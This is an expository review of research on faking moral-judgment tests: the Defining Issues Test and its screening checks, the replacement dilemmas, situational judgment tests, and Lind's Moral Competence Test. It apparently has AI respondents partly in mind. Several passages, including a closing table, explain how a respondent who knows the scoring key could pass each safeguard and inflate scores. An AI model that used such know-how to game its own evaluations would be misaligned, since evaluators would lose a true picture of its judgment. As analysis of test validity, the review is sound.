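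Later attempts to repeat the political experiment had mixed results. Most were by accounting researchers, who had begun to use the DIT heavily to study professional ethics. Bernardi and colleagues describe two experiments by Fisher and Sweeney, with 112 and 137 accounting undergraduates. Students first took the DIT as themselves. Two weeks later, the experimenters randomly assigned them to answer as an "extremely liberal" or an "extremely conservative" person. P scores rose in the liberal role and fell in the conservative one.

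Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001), in *DIT scores and political ideology*, could not reproduce Fisher and Sweeney's results. Their 98 accounting students, from three private institutions in the eastern United States, took the test twice within three weeks. Scores rose slightly but not significantly in both roles, and Bean and colleagues suggest that practice might account for such changes. Their 2004 study of 115 students also found no support for Fisher and Sweeney's results.

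Bean and colleagues blame the earlier findings partly on how Fisher and Sweeney classified people's politics. Fisher and Sweeney used a seven-point scale and counted only people who chose the exact midpoint as moderates. Bean and colleagues used a nine-point scale with three points for each group. The objection is reasonable, but the classification is unlikely to explain the original effect. Counting some moderates as liberals or conservatives would usually blur the differences between groups, and would not make people's scores rise in one role and fall in the other.

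Two features of the 2001 replication may have made an effect harder to find. The liberals in this sample did not score higher than the others, so a student who imitated liberal classmates accurately would have gained nothing. Bean and colleagues also excluded 28 of their 126 students (22%) for failing the DIT's checks for meaningless items and inconsistent answers, and people who play a role by choosing impressive phrases are among those most likely to fail such checks. Role-playing can raise DIT scores, but not reliably enough for an evaluator to assume that everyone can do it.

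### What the role-players understood

Thornton and Thornton (1983) replied to Emler's group that the right-wing participants had not necessarily understood the items they chose when answering as radicals. They could have picked out the postconventional items by their fancy, vague wording, or because they seemed to question the existing order. Kunka finds this less convincing for answers given as a radical than for answers given as a philosopher. Questioning the existing order is arguably part of postconventional reasoning, so someone who looks for items that do so is responding to their meaning. But Kunka grants that a conservative could use political stereotypes to predict a radical's choices without understanding the reasons for them.

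Both sides cited an older study in which Rest (1973) tested which stages' arguments people could understand. Emler saw little sign of a barrier between people who reasoned mainly at Stage 4 and those who reasoned mainly at Stage 5, since 4 of the 12 in the first group understood postconventional arguments, compared with 3 of the 6 in the second. The Thorntons replied that the better measure was the highest stage a person ever used. Of the 16 people who never went above Stage 4, only one understood postconventional arguments. Of the 15 people who understood them, 12 used them at least some of the time.

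The Thorntons' count is more informative, since a person who reasons mostly at Stage 4 may still sometimes use postconventional arguments. However, Kunka notes that Rest had classified these people with an early version of Kohlberg's scoring system, which placed five of them at Stage 6. Later versions were much stricter about the higher stages. They would probably have classified some of the people who understood postconventional arguments as Stage 4 reasoners, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

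Rest's study also found that people tended to prefer the highest-stage arguments even when they showed no sign of understanding them. Rest thought they might be drawn to the complex wording, or might be giving the kind of answer that seemed appropriate on a test. Kunka accuses Rest of inconsistency, because this finding is hard to reconcile with his reading of McGeorge. If people are attracted to advanced items they do not understand, they should be able to raise their scores by choosing more of them, so a failure to fake upward cannot be due to a lack of understanding alone.

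The argument that role-players only imitate causes another problem for defenders of the DIT. If the Thorntons are right that a conservative can get a radical's score from surface cues, then a radical who has picked up the right phrases from friends can get the same score without understanding them or pretending to be anyone else. Kunka calls the argument a "two-edged sword" because it protects Kohlberg's theory by weakening the evidence from the test.

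The exchange continued in 1995, when Rest, Barnett and a third colleague published a paper on faking the DIT. Emler, Palmer-Canton and St. James answered in 1998 that DIT scores largely reflect people's political identities. Thoma, Barnett and colleagues replied for Rest's group in *What does the DIT measure?* (1999). They accepted that an experimenter can change scores by changing how people approach the test, but argued that such experiments provide "no direct evidence on the validity of the DIT."

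Thoma and colleagues have a point. The DIT could measure moral judgment in people who answer as themselves, even if others can raise their scores by playing a radical, just as an eye chart measures eyesight in everyone who hasn't memorised it. This defence works for a researcher who compares large groups of people with little reason to pretend. It is less help to an evaluator who must certify one respondent from one score, because the evaluator must first establish that the respondent was answering as itself.

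### Expecting an audience

Hogan doubted there was a clear line between answering as oneself and playing a role. In his view, people use a questionnaire to tell others who they are, much as they do in conversation. Even under standard instructions, they imagine an audience and answer accordingly. Kunka tested whether DIT scores would change if people expected a particular audience but were not told to fake their answers.

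The participants were 135 undergraduates at Loyola, a Jesuit university. Kunka first gave them a 50-item inventory of social and political attitudes and divided them into 45 conservatives, 45 moderates and 45 liberals. Kunka told 15 students in each group that they would have to explain and justify their answers to an instructor with consistently conservative views. Another 15 received the same instructions, except that one word made the instructor's views liberal instead of conservative. The last 15 expected no discussion, and Kunka promised them anonymity. All the students wrote down their thoughts about three DIT dilemmas, and Kunka promised to keep these notes confidential. They then completed the DIT items for the same dilemmas.

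The table shows the average P scores, converted from Kunka's figures into percentages.

| Political group | No audience | Conservative instructor | Liberal instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 26.9 | 38.7 | 46.2 |
| Moderates | 39.8 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| Liberals | 44.7 | 45.3 | 43.1 |

Conservatives who expected a conservative instructor scored 11.8 points higher than those who expected no audience, and conservatives who expected a liberal instructor scored 19.3 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. For comparison, junior high school students and college students differed by an average of only about 20 points in data that Rest had compiled. Moderates' and liberals' scores hardly changed. The three political groups' P scores differed significantly without an audience, but not with either one.

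The conservatives' scores do not seem to have increased because they picked items by their style, as Rest supposed Yussen's participants had done. If they had, they should also have ranked the meaningless items higher, but Kunka found no significant increase in those rankings in any group. This is weak evidence against Rest's explanation, since the three dilemmas contained only two meaningless items and each group had only 15 people.

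Conservatives also scored higher when they expected a fellow conservative, which adapting to their audience would not explain. Kunka suggests that people who must defend their opinions move towards the middle, where it is easier to answer criticism from any direction. A separate survey by Kunka supports this, as both conservative and liberal students took more moderate positions on the issues in the dilemmas if they expected an audience. The P scores fit this explanation less well, because conservatives who expected a liberal instructor scored 46, above the moderates' score of about 40 and slightly above the liberals' score.

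Alternatively, having to justify their answers may have made the conservatives think harder and recognise better arguments they had previously passed over. If so, their higher scores would reflect better reasoning, which would support the DIT. Kunka objects that moderates and liberals should then have improved as well, since their scores were still well below what some adult groups achieve. Kunka also rated how many considerations each student took into account in their written thoughts and how well they connected them, and found no significant difference between students with and without an audience. However, the instructions for the writing task may have encouraged students to defend a single position, which would have made differences harder to detect.

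Most students were unaware that their answers had changed, or unwilling to admit it. Only 12 of the 90 who expected an audience said their answers had shifted, and only three of those described a shift in the direction their group had taken. Kunka suspects that the students were sincere, and draws on the idea that people find a range of opinions acceptable on any issue and emphasise different ones in different company. The same could apply to moral reasoning. A conservative student might understand and accept some postconventional arguments but usually give more weight to others. This fits the later view of Rest's group that each person uses a mix of schemas. If so, a single test shows only the mix the person used on that occasion.

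Kunka had not tested the students on the DIT before the experiment, so the comparison depends on random assignment having produced similar groups of 15. Several students also doubted that the discussion would take place, though that would have weakened the effect. If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on some of the evidence Rest's group relies on. Kunka points out that gains in DIT scores after moral education courses could partly reflect cues about what the teachers want to hear. Kohlberg's interview may be even more susceptible to the effect, because respondents have to justify every answer to an interviewer face to face.

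### Naming the target

Fisher and Sweeney later tried a more direct instruction, in an experiment that Bernardi and colleagues also describe. They randomly divided 221 accounting undergraduates into two groups. One took the DIT under the standard instructions. They told the other group that the DIT measured moral judgment and that they wanted to know whether students could identify the statements "designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment." Unlike McGeorge's request, this asked students for what the test's designers thought best rather than what they themselves thought best.

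Conservatives scored significantly higher under these instructions than under the standard ones. Moderates' scores did not change. Liberals scored lower, though the evidence for that was weaker (p < .10). Under the standard instructions, liberals scored far above the other two groups, but when everyone was looking for the highest level, the three groups' averages did not differ significantly (p = .92). *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), another paper on accounting ethics, also presents a between-subjects experiment as evidence that the DIT is politically biased.

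Fisher and Sweeney concluded that the DIT underestimates the moral reasoning of conservatives and overestimates that of liberals. On their account, some conservatives understand the postconventional items but pass over them because they sound liberal, while some liberals choose them because they sound liberal, without understanding them. The result suggests that part of the usual difference between the groups comes from what people prefer rather than what they can recognise. It could also explain why McGeorge found no overall change, since a rise among conservatives and a fall among liberals would partly cancel out.

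Bernardi and colleagues again object to the classification of moderates. Their 2004 experiment repeated the political role-playing but not this instruction, so it does not show whether the result would hold with their nine-point scale. Even if it does, the students did not become experts at the test. Knowing that some items counted as the highest level brought the groups' scores together but did not raise the scores of every group.

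### Applicants with something to gain

The participants in all these experiments gained nothing from a high score, whereas a job applicant or a company seeking approval for a product has a strong reason to want one. Research on faking under real incentives comes mainly from personnel selection and often concerns situational judgment tests, in which people judge possible responses to difficult situations at work or in training. Like the DIT, these tests present dilemmas whose answers can't be proved correct, but they don't measure stages of moral reasoning.

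Laboratory studies show that people can fake situational judgment tests. In one that de Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2019) review in *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting*, students who tried to fake scored 0.89 standard deviations higher than students who answered honestly. Another study found a larger effect when people had to say what they would do (0.92) than what one should do (0.71). The DIT is closer to the second kind, since respondents judge which considerations are important. Real job applicants scored higher than existing employees in one study and lower in another, but the two groups may have differed in experience as well as in motive.

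De Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. In 2017, 317 applicants to a Dutch medical school took a situational judgment test at an orientation day, and took it again three months later on the day of the admission tests. Both times they rated how appropriate various responses were. De Leng and colleagues scored the ratings in three ways. Scores were higher on the admission day, but only with methods that controlled for how people use a rating scale.

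The difference arises because such tests usually deduct points for every step between a person's ratings and a consensus judgment. On the admission day, applicants used the ends of the scale significantly more often, which can hide an improvement. In an invented example, the consensus ratings of three responses, on a scale from 1 to 7, are 6, 5 and 2. An applicant first rates them 5, 5 and 3, a total distance of 2. On the admission day, the same applicant rates them 7, 6 and 1, a total distance of 3. By this measure the applicant has got worse, but the second set of ratings puts the responses in the correct order, while the first set rated two of them as equal. One remedy is to convert each set of ratings to the same average and spread before comparing them. The total distance is then about 0.63 for the first set and 0.23 for the second, which shows an improvement.

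An evaluator who used only the uncorrected scores would have concluded that the applicants had not faked. The same mistake could happen with moral-judgment tests that rely on ratings. The DIT's P score uses only rankings, so a habit of choosing extreme ratings would not affect it. Hau had already suggested analysing both rankings and ratings to understand how people approach the test.

The study probably understates how much applicants adjust their answers when admission depends on the result, because de Leng and colleagues had to tell them, for ethical reasons, that the test would not influence the decision. But everyone had to take the tests in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study still suggests that people adjust their answers even when only the setting reminds them of what they stand to gain.

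Most people would guess that a future doctor should listen to a worried patient and own up to a mistake, so medical school applicants who try harder to look good move their answers towards the scoring key. On the DIT, people who try harder to look good may instead move their answers towards their own idea of moral maturity, which for a conservative may be respect for law and order. McGeorge's participants had to guess what would count as a good answer, and none of the instructions in these experiments identified the postconventional items.

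All three explanations of why people failed to fake higher scores depend on their not knowing how the items were scored. With the scoring key, someone who cannot recognise reasoning above their own level can still rank the right items first, someone who sincerely prefers Stage 4 arguments can set that preference aside, and nobody needs to imitate a philosopher. A respondent with the key can get the highest possible score without having any view about the Heinz dilemma.

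## Screening checks and replacement dilemmas in the Defining Issues Test

Rest's group designed the DIT's safeguards for more ordinary problems than a respondent who has the scoring key. People often take the test in groups and anonymously, and some have filled in the answer bubbles to draw Christmas trees. Rest and colleagues therefore use response-pattern checks, rules that invalidate a completed test based on the pattern of its answers. They know of no way to repair a test that fails, so they discard all of it. In the DIT-2 study, they replaced the original "standard checks" with more lenient "new checks". They also replaced the dilemmas, which matters if respondents may already know the old ones.

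### The four checks

The checks flag people who answer at random, leave out too many answers, choose items by their style, or give nearly every item the same rating.

| Problem | Standard checks: invalid if | New checks: invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | More than eight ratings conflict with the top two ranks in one dilemma, or conflicts occur in more than two dilemmas | Weighted conflicts with all four ranks total more than 200 |
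| Missing answers | Two whole dilemmas are missing | More than three ratings are missing in each of two dilemmas, or more than six ranks are missing overall |
| Choosing by style | Meaningless items get 8 or more ranking points | Meaningless items get more than 10 ranking points |
| Failing to discriminate | More than eight items have the same rating in two or more dilemmas | At least 11 of the 12 items have the same rating in two or more dilemmas |

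Researchers do not all use the same cutoffs. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (2024), which used a Norwegian translation of DIT-2, still lists a meaningless-item score above 8 as a possible reason for exclusion. Someone who skips two of DIT-2's five dilemmas leaves out eight ranks and so fails the new check, even though the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* require answers to only three dilemmas for a valid score.

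The meaningless items are the only check aimed at people who want to look good. They earn points by rank, as postconventional items do for the P score. Under the new rule, a person can rank a meaningless item first in two dilemmas (4 points each) and fourth in two others (1 point each), for 10 points in total, and still pass. Under the old rule, the two first places alone would have invalidated the test.

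According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, people who don't understand the argument behind a DIT item can't tell it apart from one with complicated wording but no meaning. Suppose that each dilemma in DIT-2 contains one meaningless item, and that someone ranks the lofty-sounding items highest without knowing which make sense. Choi and colleagues list three postconventional items in four of the dilemmas and two in the other. The meaningless items would then average 13 of the 50 ranking points, which is over the cutoff. The check should catch many people who choose by style alone, though some will pass by luck.

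### Comparing ratings with rankings

The check for random answers has always removed the most people. It compares how respondents rate items with how they rank them. No item should have a higher rating than the one ranked first, only the first-ranked item may have a higher rating than the second, and so on. The new check weights each exception by 4, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the rank it conflicts with.

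A hypothetical respondent ranks four items in the famine dilemma and rates them as the table shows. The respondent rates one of the eight unranked items as having great importance, two as having much importance, and the other five as having some importance or less.

| Rank | Rating of that item | Conflicting items | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Much | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Second | Some | 5 | 3 | 15 |
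| Third | Great | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | Much | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 24 |

Two items, the third-ranked one and an unranked one, have higher ratings than the first-ranked item. Five items conflict with the second rank: the third- and fourth-ranked items and three unranked ones. If the other four dilemmas have the same conflicts, the total is 120, well below the cutoff of 200. The standard checks would have removed this person for having conflicts in more than two dilemmas. Yet the answers could easily come from someone who thought seriously about the famine and changed their mind between rating and ranking. Rest and colleagues accept that conscientious people sometimes do this.

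Rest and colleagues give the possible range of the total as 0 to 600 for five dilemmas, but their rule allows a maximum of 500. At most, 11 items can conflict with the first rank, 10 with the second, 9 with the third and 8 with the fourth, so the maximum for one dilemma is 44 + 30 + 18 + 8 = 100. The figure of 600 would be right for the six dilemmas of DIT-1. It would also result from mistakenly counting all 12 items against every rank in five dilemmas.

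The lower maximum affects how strict the cutoff is. If someone ranks and rates at random, using all five ratings equally often, any other item has a 40% chance of being rated higher than a given ranked item. The expected total is 40% of 500, or 200, which is exactly the cutoff, so about half of such tests would pass this check. The old rule would have caught nearly all of them, since random answers almost always produce conflicts in at least three dilemmas. Some of the tests that pass would fail because of the meaningless items, and the scoring program may count more than the published rule mentions. The Center now describes the score as a running total of all four checks, with the same cutoff of 200. Still, anyone who relies on this check should first try it on many random answer sheets.

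### Setting the cutoffs

Rest and colleagues found the new cutoffs by trial and error. They made bogus answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others by filling in the bubbles to form pictures. They then looked for cutoffs that would reject every bogus sheet but accept most real ones without weakening the test's validity results.

Testing a rule on known failures is sensible, but cutoffs that work on made-up answer sheets may miss real carelessness, because the answers of a person who loses interest halfway through don't resemble random numbers. *Careless responding detection revisited* (2024) describes a more realistic design, in which experimenters randomly assigned 357 German-speaking conscripts to answer a questionnaire carefully, answer the last third carelessly, or answer all of it carelessly. The experimenters therefore knew who had been careless, and the careless answers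 came from real people.

Rest and colleagues also judged the cutoffs partly by whether the validity results held up, so good results with those cutoffs are less surprising. They acknowledge that other samples may need different cutoffs, and the Center's scoring service let researchers experiment with them. None of the bogus sheets they describe imitated a careful person trying to get a high score, so catching those sheets tells us little about whether the checks would catch such a person.

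### Whom the checks removed

All 200 participants in the DIT-2 study took both versions of the test. The standard checks removed 46 of them (23%) on DIT-1, while the new checks removed only 8 (4%) on DIT-2. When Rest and colleagues applied the new checks to the DIT-1 answers, they removed about 8% of participants, so most of the difference came from the checks rather than the stories.

Discarding fewer doubtful tests might seem likely to weaken the results, but most of the correlations became stronger.

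| Version, score and checks | Tests kept | Correlation with education | Correlation with views on civil liberties | The same, controlling for politics and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIT-2, N2, new checks | 192 | .69 | .50 | .51 |
| DIT-1, N2, new checks | 183 | .68 | .54 | .52 |
| DIT-2, P, standard checks | 154 | .62 | .55 | .42 |
| DIT-1, P, standard checks | 154 | .62 | .48 | .40 |

Rest and colleagues attribute this to who remained in the sample. The standard checks removed 58% of the ninth-graders but 8% of the graduate and professional students. As a result, ninth-graders fell from about 24% of the original sample to about 13% of those who passed. The new checks removed 11% of the ninth-graders and one graduate student. Most low scorers were ninth-graders, so the standard checks narrowed the range of scores, which usually weakens correlations.

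The old checks had therefore been removing people partly based on the trait the test was supposed to measure. The ninth-graders may have been careless or found the items hard to read. Or they may have had no settled view of which considerations mattered most, in which case their conflicting ratings and rankings accurately reflected their thinking. The checks can't distinguish between these explanations. Carelessness is also related to personality. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* (2025) cites research by Maniaci and Rogge in which people who described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and open to experience tended to be less careless. A study that screens out careless people may end up with a sample that is more conscientious than the population it came from.

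The stronger correlations also don't prove that the new checks keep only good data. Because 14 of DIT-2's 60 items are postconventional, someone who ranked items at random would get an average P score of about 23, which was also the average for ninth-graders on DIT-1. If some ninth-graders answered at random and stayed in the sample, their scores would look much like their classmates' real ones, and the correlation with education would barely weaken. Researchers who use such checks should report how many people they removed from each group and whether putting them back changes the results.

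### New dilemmas for old ones

Rest's group had kept DIT-1 unchanged for more than 25 years so that results from different studies would be comparable. By the 1990s it was showing its age. One dilemma treated the Vietnam War as a current event, and one item called Asian Americans "Orientals". Rest and colleagues wrote five new stories that closely followed five of the old ones:

| DIT-1 dilemma | DIT-2 replacement |
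|---|---|
| Heinz steals a drug for his dying wife | A father considers stealing food during a famine |
| A neighbour considers reporting an escaped prisoner who has led a good life | A reporter considers publishing a damaging story about a political candidate |
| A principal considers stopping a student newspaper | A school board chair considers holding a dangerous open meeting |
| A doctor considers giving a dying patient a fatal dose | A doctor considers giving a frail patient an overdose of painkiller |
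| Students protest against the Vietnam War | Students demonstrate against US foreign policy |

The researchers revising the Defining Issues Test dropped its sixth dilemma, about hiring a minority worker, because it contributed less to the test's validity than the others. After discussing drafts among themselves, they asked members of a graduate seminar to take the new test and comment on it, then revised it again. They found the work "surprisingly straightforward and swift" and concluded that there was nothing special about Kohlberg's dilemmas.

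The new stories were meant to modernise the test, not to counter prior study, but they are also an obvious defence against familiarity. A respondent who does well on the Heinz dilemma only because they have seen it before should score lower on a parallel form, a version that measures the same thing with different questions. This works only if people who know neither version score similarly on both.

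Scores on DIT-1 and DIT-2 correlated .79 when Rest and colleagues used N2 and the new checks for both. Because neither test is perfectly reliable, the correlation would fall below 1 even if both measured exactly the same trait. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of .81 for each test, this gives .79 / √(.81 × .81), or about .98. Rest and colleagues estimate .95 to .99, depending on the sample and scoring, so on average the two versions measure nearly the same thing.

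The agreement is less reassuring for a single respondent. If scores on both versions have the same average and a standard deviation of about 17, as N2 scores did in this study, a correlation of .79 means the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. College seniors and graduate students differed by only 13 points on DIT-2. A respondent who scores 10 points higher on the famous dilemmas than on the new ones may therefore have no special knowledge of the famous ones. The correlation of .79 is also partly due to the wide range of ages in the sample. When Rest and colleagues controlled for education, it fell to .62. To detect familiarity, an evaluator needs a large difference, or an average over many respondents or many new dilemmas.

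Replacing the stories changed the validity results little. With the same scoring and checks, the old and new versions had almost identical correlations with education. Rest and colleagues had expected the new dilemmas to improve the test and were surprised that the gains came from the scoring and the checks. When they changed only the scoring or only the checks, the results mostly fell in between, so neither change alone explains the improvement. The correlations with views on civil liberties don't fit this pattern, because the highest simple correlation, .55, came from the new stories with the old scoring.

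An old test can be replaced without losing validity, which is useful because evaluators may have to do so repeatedly. The DIT-2 study contains the complete famine dilemma and has been in print since 1999, so the replacement is no longer new either. Longer tests don't help much, since combining all 11 stories raised Cronbach's alpha to .90 but the correlation with education only from .69 to .73.

The new stories are also a weak defence against test-wiseness. Rest and colleagues changed the circumstances, the wording and the order of the items, but kept the same moral issues and kinds of item. Memorising that a particular Heinz item counts as postconventional doesn't help on DIT-2, but someone who has learned to recognise postconventional items can do so just as well in a story about a famine.

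Keeping the scoring key private helps a little. Researchers could buy a $50 manual and calculate DIT-1 P scores themselves, but only the Center for the Study of Ethical Development scores DIT-2. Its *DIT-2 Scoring Requirements* now restrict the service to the full online version, at $5.50 per participant. Even so, Rest's group has published the theory behind the items in detail, and a reader who understands it can work out much of the key.

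In its FAQs, the Center for the Study of Ethical Development advises researchers who test people before and after a course to use the same version both times. Different versions add measurement error, and there is little evidence that taking the test once raises a person's next score, especially over a semester. This is good advice for measuring what students have learned, but it is less useful for testing a respondent who may remember every item or have studied the scoring. For that respondent, unfamiliar questions may be worth the extra error.

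### Estimating how much people fake

Researchers can try to estimate how much each person has faked and adjust the scores, instead of discarding suspicious tests. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (Seitz, Spengler and Meiser, 2025) describes doing this with a personality test that 3,046 people had taken when they applied for apprenticeships at a German financial organisation. The test measured five broad personality traits using 48 statements, each with seven possible answers.

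Their model gives the probability that a person chooses answer k to a statement as

P(k) = exp(g_k + Σ a_d s_dk θ_d) / Σ_m exp(g_m + Σ a_d s_dm θ_d)

The sums over d cover the possible influences on the answer: the five traits, habits of choosing extreme or midpoint answers, and faking. The sum over m covers the seven possible answers. θ_d is a person's level on influence d. The weight s_dk describes how strongly influence d favours answer k, a_d is the influence's overall effect on the statement, and g_k adjusts for how popular answer k is in general.

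To set the weights for faking, Seitz and colleagues asked 63 people to imagine applying for an apprenticeship at a bank and to rate how desirable each answer would look. The most desirable answer is not always the one that indicates the most of a trait. For example, strong agreement may look best for a statement about being well organised, while a moderate answer may look best for one about being talkative. Because of this, the model can separate faking from the traits.

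Adding faking to the model improved its fit to the applicants' answers and reduced some suspiciously high correlations between traits. The correlation between conscientiousness and emotional stability fell from .41 to .06. Seitz and colleagues then compared 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 apprentices who already had jobs and so had little reason to fake. The applicants' estimated faking was one standard deviation higher, and the differences between the groups' trait scores shrank once the model accounted for faking. Applicants with higher intelligence scores also tended to have higher faking scores, though the correlation was only .21. These results suggest that the model detects something real, but Seitz and colleagues say that further studies must show whether the adjusted scores describe people's traits more accurately.

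The method would be difficult to use with the DIT. Seitz and colleagues explain that faking can't be separated from a trait if the test measures only that trait and every item looks more desirable the more of the trait it indicates. An honest person with a high level of the trait and a faker with a lower level would then be equally likely to give each answer. The DIT's overall scores treat moral judgment as a single dimension. The model might still detect fakers who follow their own idea of maturity, such as the conservatives who may see respect for law and order as the most admirable answer. But a person who knows the scoring will aim for the answers that indicate postconventional reasoning. Seitz and colleagues recognise a similar problem with their own test, since some applicants may know that scorers add up the ratings and choose the highest ones regardless of how each answer looks.

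### What the safeguards assume

*More than just noise* (2026), a paper on careless survey answers, distinguishes carelessness from impression management, in which people adjust their answers to look good. Most of the DIT's checks are for carelessness. The meaningless items and the model of Seitz and colleagues address attempts to look good, but they work best when the respondent doesn't know how the test is scored, and none of the checks is designed to catch a careful respondent who does.

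| Safeguard | What it assumes about the respondent | How a careful person who knows the scoring can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ratings with rankings | People who answer at random will contradict themselves | Give the top-ranked items the highest ratings |
| Limits on missing answers | Unmotivated people skip questions | Answer every question |
| Meaningless items | People who choose by style can't recognise nonsense | Leave the meaningless items out of the ranking |
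| Limits on identical ratings | Unmotivated people don't distinguish between items | Rate postconventional items high and personal-interest items low, which also raises the N2 score |
| Replacement dilemmas | People have learned particular stories or items | Recognise the same kinds of item in the new stories |
| Statistical model of faking | Fakers agree on which answers look good, and these are not always the highest-scoring ones | Choose the highest-scoring answers |

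## A test that scores consistency instead of preference

None of the DIT's safeguards changes its basic scoring, so respondents still gain points by favouring postconventional items. Georg Lind of the University of Konstanz, whose use of ratings partly inspired the N2 score, objected to that scoring. In a German book chapter, *Bildung versus Sozialisation I*, Lind argues that a P score shows how strongly people prefer principled arguments but gives little evidence of whether they can use principles to examine their own opinions. The DIT never presents them with arguments for the other side.

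Lind's alternative is the Moral Competence Test (MCT), first developed in 1976 and earlier called the Moral Judgment Test. *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) defines moral competence as the ability to solve conflicts through moral principles, thinking and discussion instead of violence, deceit or submission to others. Testing an ability requires a task, and Lind chose judging an opponent's arguments on their merits. Keasey's experiments in the 1970s had suggested that most people do this badly.

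### How the C-score works

The MCT has two dilemmas. In one, two workers take illegal action against their company, and in the other a doctor performs euthanasia. Respondents first say whether the action was right or wrong. They then rate six arguments for it and six against it, from −4 (completely unacceptable) to +4 (completely acceptable). Lind wrote one argument on each side for each of Kohlberg's six stages, and experts on the stages reviewed them. A completed test contains 24 ratings, one for each stage on each side of each dilemma.

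The C-score is 100 times the variation due to stage, divided by the total variation in the ratings:

C = 100 × 4 Σ (m_k − m)² / Σ (x − m)²

Here x is a single rating, m is the average of all 24 ratings, and m_k is the average of the four ratings at stage k. The numerator sums over the six stages, and the denominator sums over all 24 ratings.

If a respondent gives every argument at the same stage the same rating, whichever side it supports, all the variation is due to stage and the C-score is 100. Another respondent might give +3 to every argument for their own side and −3 to every argument against it. Each stage then has two ratings of +3 and two of −3, so all six stage averages are 0 and the C-score is 0.

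Most people fall between these extremes. The next table shows a respondent who prefers higher stages but also favours their own side, and who gives the same ratings in both dilemmas.

| Stage | Argument for own side | Argument against | Stage average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The variation due to stage is 4 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 40. Each rating also lies 2 points above or below its stage average because of its side, which adds 24 × 4 = 96, for a total of 136. The C-score is 100 × 40/136, or about 29. That would be a respectable score, since Lind reports that group averages rarely exceed 30.

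One problem with the formula is that the order of the stages doesn't affect the score. If the respondent in the table had preferred Stage 1 to Stage 6 by the same margins, the score would still be 29. Someone who consistently rated arguments about punishment highest could score 100. Lind reports people's preferences among the stages separately, and an evaluator would need both results.

The other concerns people who answer at random. Their stage averages will differ by chance, and stage will account for 5/23 of the variation on average, which gives a C-score of about 22. According to *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students*, Lind regards a score above 20 as desirable for living in a free society without external control. Roughly half of random answer sheets would score above 20. Real answers are clearly not random, because people in many studies prefer the stages in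 the predicted order. But a C-score in the low 20s alone cannot show that a respondent read the arguments.

### Lind's faking experiments

Lind claims that people can fake higher moral preferences but not higher C-scores. The first experiment behind this claim adapted a study by Emler and colleagues, who had people answer the DIT as radicals or conservatives. Fifty-three students and educated adults took the MCT as themselves, then again as a left-wing or right-wing person.

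| Participants | Role | Own C-score | C-score in the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Left-wing | 36.3 | 18.1 |
| Left-wing | Right-wing | 38.6 | 10.5 |
| Moderate | Left-wing | 25.4 | 17.2 |
| Moderate | Right-wing | 34.2 | 18.4 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 25.5 | 8.8 |
| Right-wing | Right-wing | 27.0 | 6.0 |

Lind points to the right-wing participants who answered as left-wingers. Left-wing participants scored highest when answering as themselves, so a successful imitation should have raised the right-wingers' scores from about 25 to the high 30s. Instead, the scores fell to 9. Lind concludes that people cannot simulate moral competence, and that Emler's group had shown only that people can simulate attitudes.

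The other rows of the table make this conclusion doubtful. Left-wingers who played left-wingers lost half their score, although they only had to imitate people like themselves. A likely reason is that anyone told to play a partisan will accept that side's arguments and reject the rest, which lowers a C-score. The participants' low scores are therefore weak evidence of what they could have done if Lind had asked them to imitate a fair-minded judge.

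Wolfgang Wasel improved on this design in a 1994 thesis at Konstanz, which Lind summarises in the same chapter. Wasel asked people to imitate real individuals whose C-scores were known. Low-scoring participants (27.2 on average) imitated people who averaged 57.4, but scored only 23.9 when imitating them. High-scoring participants (54.1) imitated people who averaged 34.6, and their scores fell to 44.0.

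This is better evidence for Lind, because nobody had to play a political type. Still, imitating someone's C-score requires knowing how that person treats opposing arguments, and few people know this even about their friends. The low scorers may have lacked this knowledge rather than the ability. Lind also doesn't mention explaining the scoring to participants in either experiment. The results suggest that people do not raise their C-scores by accident while pretending to be someone else, but they don't show whether people could raise them on purpose.

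### Whether the C-score measures competence

Lind's case for the test's validity rests partly on two predictions from Kohlberg's theory. People should prefer the six stages in order, and their ratings of neighbouring stages should correlate more strongly than their ratings of distant ones. The first prediction is bold because six stages can be ordered in 720 ways, and Lind reports that studies have confirmed it almost unanimously. But both predictions concern how people rate the stages, so they could hold even if the C-score measured nothing of interest.

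A third prediction is that people with higher C-scores will prefer the higher stages more clearly. Lind reports that every MCT study supports it. But part of this agreement probably comes from how the C-score is calculated. Since most people rank the stages in the same order, someone whose ratings vary more by stage will usually have both a higher C-score and a clearer preference for the top stages.

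Lind also responds to the suspicion that the score reflects verbal skill, citing brain scans by Kristin Prehn's team at the Charité hospital in Berlin. People with lower C-scores showed longer activity in a region at the front of the brain while considering moral problems, but not linguistic ones. This suggests that in people the score is related to something beyond language. The scans have no obvious counterpart for a language model.

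The most serious challenge comes from Biggs and Colesante (2015), whose abstract appears in the ethics-teaching guide *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*. They found that the test met Lind's own criteria in two American samples totaling 772 people. But after controlling for which stages people preferred, they also found that higher C-scores went with less democratic attitudes and more dogmatism, the opposite of what you would expect from a measure of the ability to discuss moral conflicts fairly.

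The formula suggests an explanation, because a C-score rises when someone applies the same standard to both sides, whatever that standard is. Once a researcher controls for a preference for higher stages, much of what remains may be consistency, and a rigid person can be very consistent. On this view, a high C-score is a good sign only in people whose standard is good.

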